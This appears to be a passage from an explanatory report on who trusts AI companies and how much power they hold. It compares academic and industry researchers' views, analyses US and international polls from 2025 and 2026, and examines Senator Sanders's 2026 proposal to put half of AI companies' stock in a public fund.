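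But Pew's company experts were a broad group, and many probably had no special knowledge of the leading developers. A data scientist at a bank knows little more about OpenAI's safeguards than a professor does. The data scientist may know that their own employer uses AI carefully and assume that other companies do too.

Knowledge can also reduce confidence. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people slightly further from it. The 13 current and former employees who signed the critical letter of 2024 also seem to have become less trusting because of what they knew.

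### How much could caution explain?

Industry staff may have doubts that they don't report in surveys, because they fear being identified or feel disloyal criticising their employer. If so, the gap between their answers and academics' should be smaller in surveys that offer more anonymity, and staff should be franker about competitors than about their own company.

Researchers worry about being identified. Most of the 12 people Sam Work interviewed agreed to take part only if the dissertation withheld their names and workplaces. But academics were among those who set this condition, so caution may affect answers in both sectors.

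In Pew's survey, 61 percent of company experts did not report low confidence in companies. For caution to explain the whole gap between them and academics, about one-third of that group (21 out of 61) would have had to hide their real opinion. In 2022, 42 percent of industry respondents rejected the statement about private firms, and more than half of them (24 out of 42) would have had to be hiding agreement. The Pew figure is just about believable, but the 2022 figure isn't, especially since most other industry respondents were willing to agree.

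Survey researchers can measure this kind of caution with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer puts profit before safety". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. Comparing that figure with the share who agree when asked directly would show how much staff hold back. None of the four surveys in the table reported using a list experiment for its questions about companies.

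### Academics with industry money

All of these comparisons separate academics from industry staff, but many people belong to both groups. Two of the 12 researchers interviewed in 2016 were on loan from universities to companies, and another thought that joint posts helped to prevent a brain drain. Academics told Berman and colleagues that they had to move between the sectors because university jobs were insecure.

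Many who stay in universities also depend on companies. In the same interviews, academics said that national funders and universities reward partnerships with industry, sometimes with promotion. Some had changed their research to suit companies' interests or described it differently to make it look more relevant. A humanities scholar admitted making "a pragmatic choice" to build a career that the university would recognise. The six networks all had "AI" in their branding and existed partly to bring in partners, so their members probably had closer links with industry than most academics do.

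Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, report that Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) found that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The share of authors with such ties could be much lower. If every paper had three authors and ties were spread at random, 26 percent of authors would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.59.

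Abdalla and Abdalla also found that companies gave universities more money when their public image got worse, and compared this with the tobacco industry's tactics. Giziński and colleagues worry that such comparisons encourage a one-sided view. They traced how ideas spread by checking whether papers that cite an earlier paper also use its terms. The ideas most likely to spread came about equally from large technology companies, universities and collaborations between them, and the collaborations produced the most-cited papers. This is decent evidence against the idea that companies alone set the agenda, but it doesn't show who chose the topics of the joint papers or what academics would have worked on with other funding.

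Industry money could widen or narrow the gap between academics and industry staff. Academics who depend on a company may criticize it less, in which case independent academics are even more critical than the surveys suggest. Or they may be harsher because they have seen how funding changes research. The interviews offer some support for both, since several academics mainly feared that companies would lose interest in their work, while others thought industry influence could stifle promising ideas. Researchers could test this by asking academics about their funding and past employers, then comparing the views of those with and without industry ties.

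### Following the same people

Company staff may trust companies more because people who already trusted them chose to work there, or because staff came to trust them after joining. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues call for panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, to track how researchers' attitudes change.

The most useful panel study would survey PhD students before they accept a job and again a year or two later. If those who went into industry already answered differently from future academics in the first round, that would show that people with different opinions choose different employers. If the gap appeared only after they started work, that would mean the job had changed either their opinions or what they were willing to say. To separate those two possibilities, researchers would need something like a list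 experiment in each round.

Even with a panel, it would be hard to distinguish inside knowledge from loyalty, because new employees acquire both at once. People who leave companies could help, since they keep what they know but no longer depend on the salary. But they aren't typical. In the 2016 interviews, one researcher had returned to academia after their company turned to short-term work for clients, and another after theirs laid off their whole group. Former employees may also still be bound by confidentiality agreements.

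The study would need only about 85 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as big as Pew's. But only 145 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took academic jobs in 2024. If 17 percent of them replied, as in the 2019 survey, researchers would need more than three years of graduates to find 85.

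## Opinion polls of 2025 and 2026 on the power of AI companies

Few members of the public work for AI companies or compete with them for computing power, so their reasons for trusting or distrusting these companies differ from those of researchers. In polls from 2025 and 2026 about the companies' power, a majority of Americans usually gave the critical answer. The size of that majority varied a lot with the wording of the question, and some of the best-known results are about "Big Tech" in general rather than the companies that make AI.

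### Four questions about power

Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports a YouGov poll for the Little Tech Association, a new group that represents about 200 technology companies and wants limits on the largest ones. CBS News (2026) also used YouGov, for its own coverage. A year earlier, the pollster Scott Rasmussen surveyed voters for Napolitan News Service's *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users* (2025). *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results of a Morning Consult poll that presented people with a list of statements about American AI companies.

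| Poll | Question (shortened) | Respondents | Critical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Tech Association/YouGov, 6–13 July 2026 | Do Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power? | 1,275 adults | 71% (2% said too little) |
| CBS News/YouGov, 13–15 May 2026 | Are AI companies encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power"? | 2,064 adults | 78% |
| Napolitan/RMG Research, 23–24 July 2025 | Does AI give more power to the companies that create it or to its users? | 1,000 registered voters | 59% |
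| Morning Consult, 6 May 2026 | Which statements about US AI companies do you agree with? ("They have too much influence") | 1,048 adults | 30% |

The margin of error is about 3 points in each case, so chance explains little of the spread from 30 to 78 percent.

CBS News asked what AI companies are trying to do, not whether they already have too much power. Respondents answered yes or no to each of four possible aims. Gaining power got a yes from 78 percent, but majorities also said yes to making scientific and medical advances (71 percent) and making people's tasks easier (68 percent). At least 49 percent (78 + 71 − 100) must therefore have said yes to both gaining power and making scientific and medical advances. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes gaining power and replacing workers as the top motives that people see, but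 the pollsters didn't ask anyone to rank the aims.

Napolitan's respondents compared companies with users. A respondent could easily think that OpenAI gains more power from ChatGPT than its users do and not object, since the same is true of many products.

Morning Consult's 30 percent is low mainly because of the question format. Respondents could tick any of 16 criticisms and ticked 4.8 on average, so the average criticism got 30 percent, the same as "They have too much influence". More respondents ticked spreading misinformation (39 percent) and threatening jobs (38 percent), and fewer ticked the risk of ending human civilisation (20 percent). Leaving the influence box blank did not mean disagreeing with the statement, and many who did so would probably have said yes to a direct question.

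A fifth poll, conducted by Morning Consult in December 2025, surveyed 1,800 voters about political power. Its sponsor was the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies. Most voters thought technology companies had too much influence in Washington, and 49 percent thought President Trump's AI policies followed a pro-Big Tech agenda, according to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026). The group's press release, *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), adds that voters thought, by two to one, that the administration was too close to large technology companies.

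### Why Fox and Gallup seem to disagree

In December 2025, Gallup found that Americans considered big government the greatest threat to the country (*Perceived Threat From Big Business Growing*). Six months later, Fox News found that voters feared Big Tech more (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). The results seem to conflict because the polls offered different answer options.

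| Greatest threat | Fox, June 2019 | Fox, June 2026 | Gallup, December 2025, with "big technology" | Gallup, December 2025, traditional question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big government | 58% | 47% | 45% | 57% |
| Big Tech or big technology | 35% | 52% | 32% | not offered |
| Big business | not offered | not offered | 20% | 37% |
| Big labour | not offered | not offered | 3% | 5% |

In the 2026 Fox poll, 47 percent chose big government, close to the 45 percent who chose it in Gallup's four-way question. Fox offered one company option, Big Tech, while Gallup offered two, technology and business. Gallup's two company options add up to 52 percent, the same as Fox's figure for Big Tech.

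The match is partly luck, because the options can explain the whole difference only if nearly everyone who chose big business would also pick technology companies over government, and some of them surely wouldn't. The options also can't explain the results for Republicans. Six in ten Republicans chose big government in Gallup's four-way question, so at most four in ten would have picked technology if government were the only alternative, but Fox found Republicans split between the two.

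Opinion may have moved in the six months between the polls, as data centres became a campaign issue. The pollsters also surveyed different people. Gallup asked adults in its online panel the four-way question, while Fox surveyed 1,002 registered voters, three-quarters of them by phone and the rest online after receiving a text message.

Fox's headline result, a 5-point lead for Big Tech, is within the margin of error. That margin is 3 points for each percentage but about 6 points for the lead, because a sampling error that raises one side's share usually lowers the other's. The poll is therefore better evidence that voters fear the two about equally than that they fear Big Tech more.

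The change since 2019 is much too big to be chance. The government had a 23-point lead then, so the balance moved 28 points towards Big Tech. Some of this could be due to changes in the survey method. All respondents answered by phone in 2019, and 7 percent said they didn't know, compared with about 1 percent in 2026. The 2019 question also came straight after a series about whether the federal government, the tax service, the FBI and other organisations had too much power (Fox News, 2019), which may have made people think of government. But neither factor seems enough to explain a 17-point rise in the share choosing Big Tech.

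A change of president is an unlikely explanation too, because Trump was in office for both polls. The party in power affects how people answer questions about government. After Joe Biden replaced Trump, the share of Republicans who thought the government had too much power rose from 69 percent in 2019 to 82 percent in 2021, and the Democratic share fell from 63 to 54 percent, Fox News reported at the time.

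The traditional Gallup question dates from 1965 and has no technology option. By that measure, fear of big business is near its record of 38 percent, set in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Axios' *Near-record share of Americans see big business as greatest threat to U.S* (2026) notes that this fear tends to rise in recessions, although the United States wasn't in one this time.

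People also answer differently when they don't have to choose a side. Rasmussen (2019), in *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for October 2, 2019*, found that 20 percent of Americans feared technology companies more than the federal government, 37 percent feared both equally and 12 percent feared neither. A few months earlier, Fox had found that 35 percent feared technology companies more. Some of the 52 percent in 2026 would presumably also have chosen "both" if offered the option.

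### "Big Tech" and AI companies

The Little Tech, Fox and Gallup questions were about large technology companies in general, which many people don't take to mean the companies best known for AI. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies they had heard of. At least 92 percent had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, while 74 percent had heard of OpenAI, 54 percent of Nvidia, 47 percent of Anthropic and 15 percent of xAI. Only 1.8 percent claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up, so few people were choosing names at random.

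People who hear "Big Tech" are therefore likely to think of Amazon deliveries or Facebook, so the 71 percent who say Big Tech has too much power may not all think the same of Anthropic, which most voters had not heard of. Big Tech and AI companies overlap, however, so a person worried about the power of Google or Microsoft may have AI in mind.

Chris Anderson, a pollster who co-directs the Fox survey, connects the shift since 2019 with AI becoming part of daily life. AI may well have contributed, but criticism of technology companies was growing before ChatGPT came out. In Fox's polls, the share of voters who thought Google had too much power rose from 48 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2021. Over the same period, it rose from 43 to 52 percent for Apple, from 45 to 51 for Amazon and from 61 to 63 for Facebook.

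Asking about companies one at a time, as Fox did, also produces lower figures than asking about "Big Tech companies and their CEOs". A respondent bothered only by Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk can agree with the broad statement without objecting to Apple.

Morning Consult asked Americans who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. Laughlin reports that net trust, the share who trust an organisation minus the share who don't, was similar for AI companies (−14) and large technology companies (−18), and lower for the federal government (−28). Yet average net trust in ten AI brands, including OpenAI, Gemini and Anthropic, was +8.5 in April 2026. That question was whether each brand could be trusted "to do the right thing", and on average 58 percent of people had no opinion. Americans seem to have firmer views of AI companies as a group than of most individual companies.

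Answers about trust differed widely between two YouGov surveys. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), conducted in February and March, 47 percent of adult citizens trusted "technology companies" a great deal or somewhat to use technology responsibly. In the Little Tech poll a few months later, fewer than one in five respondents trusted Big Tech to manage the development and use of AI. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the more negative label "Big Tech", because the second question was also about AI instead of technology in general, and nearly half of the respondents trusted none of the institutions they could choose from.

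Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of adults in September 2026 had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 59 percent lacked confidence in the companies themselves. The answer options and dates differ, but people may also find it easier to distrust a billionaire they have seen on television than a company whose product they use.

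### What sponsors can change

The Little Tech Association has an interest in showing that the public fears large technology companies. Its founding members and largest funders include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp, and Axios points out that the findings fit the group's aims. YouGov chose and weighted the sample, so the sponsor probably had little influence over who answered. Sponsors have more influence over which questions pollsters ask and which results the public hears about.

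There is no clear sign that the sponsor inflated the main result. CBS News, which has no comparable stake in competition policy, found that 78 percent of its respondents thought AI companies wanted more power. The Little Tech results on policy need more careful interpretation. In that poll, 68 percent supported using existing competition laws against technology companies and only 3 percent were opposed, but 29 percent neither supported nor opposed this. Many people may never have thought about competition law, and they might change their minds after hearing the companies' arguments.

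Some sponsored polls use wording that strongly favors one answer. Public Policy Polling (2025) found that 72 percent of 541 voters supported a "Big Tech tax" in a June 2025 survey for the Tech Oversight Project. The question described the tax as a way to make the companies "pay their fair share", which made it harder to oppose. Support might have been lower if the question had also mentioned that companies could pass the cost on to customers.

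Another question for the same group, in Tech Oversight Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025), begins with the statement that data centres raise household energy bills, cause pollution and use billions of taxpayers' dollars while creating few jobs. It then asks whether lawmakers should force "Big Tech, not taxpayers" to pay the true cost. Respondents hear several arguments for one side and none for the other before answering. The answers show how voters might react to a campaign message, but not what they thought beforehand.

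Poll results also depend on which alternatives respondents are offered. Alex Bores, a Democrat who lost a congressional race in New York after the AI industry made him a leading target, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters for his new organisation in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Few people would pick the billionaires, and the answers might have been much closer if voters had been choosing between engineers at AI companies and members of Congress.

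### What people raise themselves

In the same poll for Bores, voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, a result much less helpful to his cause. People can think that AI companies have too much power and still care far more about other issues.

Open-ended questions give some idea of how often people think of company power unprompted. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April 2026. The first question was how they felt about AI. The largest group, 33 percent, had concerns but mixed feelings, and the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes. Company power was not among them, though people who want more regulation may partly want it to restrain companies.

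Slingshot then named six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Palantir, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy and surveillance, and whether companies put profit before the public good. They came closest to discussing power when they mentioned particular people or events, such as Elon Musk's ownership of the chatbot Grok.

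YouGov got a similar result even though its question prompted people to think about companies. In April 2026 it used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 people what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Practical everyday uses came up in 63 percent of the conversations, corporate responsibility and trust in 32 percent, and governance, regulation and power in 19 percent. One woman said she didn't want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman" to determine how her government acts. YouGov says the sample isn't representative, and people who agree to chat with an AI about AI probably like it more than most people do.

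These results resemble those of the UCL survey, in which most researchers thought industry's role was too big but fewer than one in ten named companies or concentrated power as their greatest worry. Many people agree with a pollster's statement about companies' power, but most don't seem to think of that power first when they think of AI.

Two large polls from October 2026 covered fears related to the power of AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question is about people controlling machines, and someone could give the same answer while being happy for Google's managers to have that control. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 54 percent of respondents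 saw a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality. This is closer to a worry about concentrated power, but it is about how AI's gains are divided, and inequality could grow even if many AI companies competed.

### Party and age

Most Democrats, independents and Republicans are suspicious of AI companies' motives. In the CBS News poll, 83 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 75 percent of Republicans thought that the companies wanted more power for themselves. The parties differed far more on government policy, with 80 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans doubting that it would ensure appropriate use of AI. In the ABC poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of inequality.

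Gallup's four-way question also shows a modest partisan difference, with 34 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans choosing big technology as the greatest threat. But the other Democrats split between business and government, while most Republicans chose government.

In 2021 Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to say Facebook had too much power, and 78 percent of Republicans didn't trust social media companies to make fair decisions about posts. By March and April 2026, Laughlin found, Republicans trusted AI brands more than Democrats did, with a net score of 18.8 compared with 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents. Neither party's opinion of technology companies looks very stable, since it seems to depend partly on what the companies do for or against its side.

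Adults under 30 were the least likely to tell CBS News that AI companies wanted more power (71 percent, compared with 81 percent of those aged 45 to 64). But in the ABC poll they were the most likely to call AI bad for society (65 percent, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over). Generation Z also had the lowest trust in AI brands in Morning Consult's tracking. Young adults may just have been less inclined to say yes to CBS News's questions, since they were also less likely than older people to say that the companies wanted to replace workers or advance science.

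### The UK, the EU and Asia

Comparable questions about company power are hard to find outside the United States. The best international figures come from Morning Consult, which tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries.

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT, April 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
| Indonesia | 54.8 | +11.0 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 |
| Spain | 35.8 | +4.0 |
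| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| France | 19.9 | +4.7 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. This describes the trend fairly well, because trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, though it rose in Britain. It describes the levels of trust less well. The seven EU countries average 20, hardly above the American score, and Sweden and the Netherlands (10.0) are both below Britain. Japan's score of 21.0 is closer to Germany's than to those of other Asian countries. Every country's score is positive, so even in Canada slightly more people trust ChatGPT than distrust it.

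The clearest divide is between richer countries, where most scores are low, and countries such as India, Vietnam and Nigeria, where they are very high. South Korea is an exception. Part of the divide could come from who takes these surveys. Respondents in poorer countries may be more educated and use the internet more than the general population there, which would also make them more likely to use ChatGPT and to like it.

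Trust in a product is a poor guide to opinions about its maker's power. In the Little Tech poll, 72 percent of Americans had used AI in the previous three months, and more than three in five of those users had found it a positive experience. These satisfied users made up at least 43 percent of all adults. Since 71 percent of adults thought Big Tech had too much power, at least 14 percent (43 + 71 − 100) both liked using AI and held that view. Indians who trust ChatGPT might also say, if asked, that OpenAI has too much power.

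## The 2026 proposal to put half of AI companies' stock in a public fund

People can think AI companies have too much power without wanting anyone else to run them. In June 2026, a pollster asked Americans about a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, to make AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. When the question left out Sanders's name, 69 percent were in favour.

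Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and had recorded no further action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will expire in early January 2027, when that Congress ends.

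### Which companies would pay, and how

The tax in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from certain AI businesses. These are AI data centres, AI chips and other AI hardware, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The tax would therefore cover many companies besides chatbot makers, including Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Hugging Face, with revenue of about $150 million, would be too small on its own.

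Companies would have to create new shares for the fund. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. Issuing 50 more to the government would give it only a third of the company (50 of 150), so the company would have to issue 100 to give it half. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but a founder who had owned 20 percent of the company would now own 10 percent.

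Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued more shares, including to pay its staff, would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It is now worth $110 billion, so the fund's half has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion. The fund paid nothing for that $5 billion, which came from the earlier private shareholders. This would make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money from investors.

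Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, far less than the roughly two years AT&T had to break itself up in the 1980s. They would owe shares only in the AI part. It is unclear which part some products would belong to. Google's search engine, for example, relies partly on foundation models.

### Who would vote the shares

The Treasury would hold the shares, and a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them. The president would appoint its seven members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in these companies, or work for one in the five years after leaving.

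The president would have to choose commissioners from seven lists of candidates, four submitted by the Senate majority leader and three by the speaker of the House. Up to four commissioners could belong to the same party. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes the lists as bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but a party that held the presidency and both chambers, as the Republicans did when Sanders introduced the bill, could probably fill a majority of the seats with its own people.

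The fund would get half of every class of share, including any that give founders extra votes. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority. It would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own proposals, but would rarely have trouble getting it.

The commission would also place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost the company money, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. Directors can replace the executives who decide what a chatbot refuses to answer, though they don't usually make those decisions themselves. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could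 work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses.

### A share of profits or a share of control

A stake in a company can bring money, votes or both. Suppose a company has 100 voting shares in private hands and pays out $1 billion in dividends. What the public gets depends on the kind of stake:

| Stake given to the public fund | Dividends | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new non-voting shares | $500 million | None |
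| 100 new voting shares, as in the Sanders bill | $500 million | 50% |
| 5% of the company in voting shares | $50 million | 5% |
| A "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions | Little or nothing | Can block those decisions |

If the fund held non-voting shares, it would receive half of the dividends and could become very rich, but the same executives would still make every decision about training and release.

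Most industry proposals are closer to this arrangement than to the bill. OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates of a voluntary stake between 1 and 5 percent. Sam Altman later floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent (Moon, 2026). An article in Tech Policy Press suggests small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from government support, such as public computing power or defence contracts.

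In 2021, Altman suggested a larger transfer, in which companies would pay 2.5 percent of their value in shares every year (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, 2026). If a fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

Sanders estimates his fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, on direct payments and services such as health care and housing. That is a little over $1,000 a year for each of about 340 million people.

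The fund could not sell shares, so the money for payments to people would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the other half of any dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, nearly as much as the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies are not yet profitable. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value instead of 5 percent, each person would get about $200.

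### What the 69 percent agreed to

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults, whether or not they had a job, on 18 and 19 June (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Most news coverage came in July. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the respondents correctly. *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) wrongly describes them as employees, and "more and more" is unjustified because the result comes from a single survey.

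Verasight told half the respondents that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". It told the other half that the senator was Bernie Sanders.

| | "A Senator" (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

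The 69 percent therefore comes from half of the sample, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The 5-point drop in total support when Verasight named Sanders could be chance. Among Republicans support fell further, from 59 to 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Without his name, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of independents were in favour. (These party figures fit a total of 69 percent only if Republicans made up at least half of the sample or people outside the three groups were much less supportive, so they are best treated as approximate.)

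Most of the support was mild, and respondents had no way to say they were unsure. When the same survey asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, 35 percent chose "I'm not sure". If the same share had chosen it on the fund proposal, and the rate of support among the rest had stayed the same, support would have been about 45 percent.

The question also left out nearly everything that makes the bill controversial, including voting rights, government-appointed directors and breaking up companies. Some supporters may have wanted public control of AI, while others may have just liked the idea of owning part of a valuable industry. The survey is good evidence that the idea appeals to many Americans when they first hear it, but it gives little indication of whether they would support the bill after a campaign against it.

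### Objections and replies

Opponents of big technology companies disagree about the idea too. The Open Markets Institute considers government stakes in AI companies unworkable. Some on the left and right also dislike the Trump administration's policy of taking stakes in other companies. The Nation (2026) reports that the anti-Trump Republican Adam Kinzinger denounced it as socialism, while the left-wing economist Robert Reich compared it to Nazism.

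Companies and investors have an obvious reason to object, since the bill would take half of what they own without paying for it. The largest AI companies didn't respond to questions from Beecher Local for its article *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). But Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him he wanted the public to have equity but couldn't support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Investors who expect to lose half of a successful company would probably put less money into new ones, especially those likely to pass the $200 million threshold.

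Sanders argues that the public deserves a share of AI companies because they built their models from the public's books, art, journalism and computer code. He also cites more than 100 existing public funds, including Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that Alaska and Norway financed their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Whether the AI proposal is similar depends on whether training a model on people's work gives them a claim on the company. Even if it does, the claim might belong to the people who made the work rather than to every American.

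Another objection is that ownership would give the government a reason to protect the companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) is sympathetic to Sanders's goals but warns that public ownership ties the public interest to corporate profits. Officials might hesitate to restrict a product if that would shrink everyone's annual payment. The bill tries to prevent this by giving the fund's directors goals besides profit and banning bailouts. But Congress would still decide how to spend the money, and voters who relied on it would presumably object if it fell.

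The proposal could also threaten free expression. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* warns that the federal government would become part owner of companies that increasingly shape what people read and believe. Many Americans who distrust AI companies also distrust the government, so this objection could weaken support for the bill if opponents raised it often.

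For anyone worried about concentration, the most serious problem is that one commission would hold half of the votes at every large AI company. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would not capture this, because it treats companies as separate even when they share an owner. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the directors at each company have the same goals. In defense of the proposal, Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter.

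### Other remedies and their support

Polls have covered some alternatives, but the questions are so different that the percentages don't rank them.

| Proposal | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Put half of AI companies' stock in a public fund | Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 69% (64% with Sanders named) |
| Tax AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | 40% |
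| Let the federal government take a significant stake in a private company | Napolitan, August 2025 | 23% |
| Use existing competition laws against technology companies | Little Tech Association/YouGov, July 2026 | 68% |
| Require independent review of the most powerful models before release | Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 89% |

The 23 percent figure comes from Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025), which also found that 56 percent of voters disapproved. The Sanders plan is much more drastic than most government stakes in companies, yet three times as many people supported it. The wording must explain some of the difference, since "a fund owned by the American public" sounds better than government ownership. Opinion may also have changed in the ten months between the polls, and people may make an exception for AI companies.

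The tax and dividend got only 40 percent because people could tick any number of seven ideas, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). It was still the most popular, just ahead of free retraining for workers (37 percent). A tax would give the public money without making the government a shareholder. Dario Amodei suggested something similar in June, saying taxes on relevant companies could fund a basic income if AI permanently reduced demand for labour.

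Rules can limit AI companies' control without changing who owns the companies. Safety rules are very popular, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. But safety rules don't protect a start-up that depends on another company's model. Access rules, such as the neutrality rule for model suppliers, would do that, although nobody seems to have polled the public on them.

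Governments could also break up ownership across layers, for example by stopping a company that trains models from owning the cloud service its rivals rent. The Sanders bill would do this only in part. It would separate Google's AI from businesses such as advertising, but the new AI company could keep its chips, data centres and models because the bill defines all three as AI. The 68 percent who favour using competition law were not asked about any particular break-up.

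Finally, a government could build its own models and decide how to train them and whom they serve. People would then have an alternative to private models, though OpenAI and Google would still control theirs. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, has made a national security case for public AI. Lockwood responds that the public sector alone can't recreate what the industry has built, partly because companies, governments and universities all contributed to it. A public model would probably also need Nvidia's chips.

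A government could take over an existing AI developer instead of starting from nothing. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes this if the two companies fail financially. They would be much cheaper then, but harder to run without large subsidies.

There seems to be no poll on whether Americans want publicly built models. The closest is a RAND survey of 2,000 adults by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, who asked what kinds of organisation people would trust to manage increasingly powerful AI. They found very strong support for monitoring AI, but people can want a public body to inspect models without wanting it to build them.
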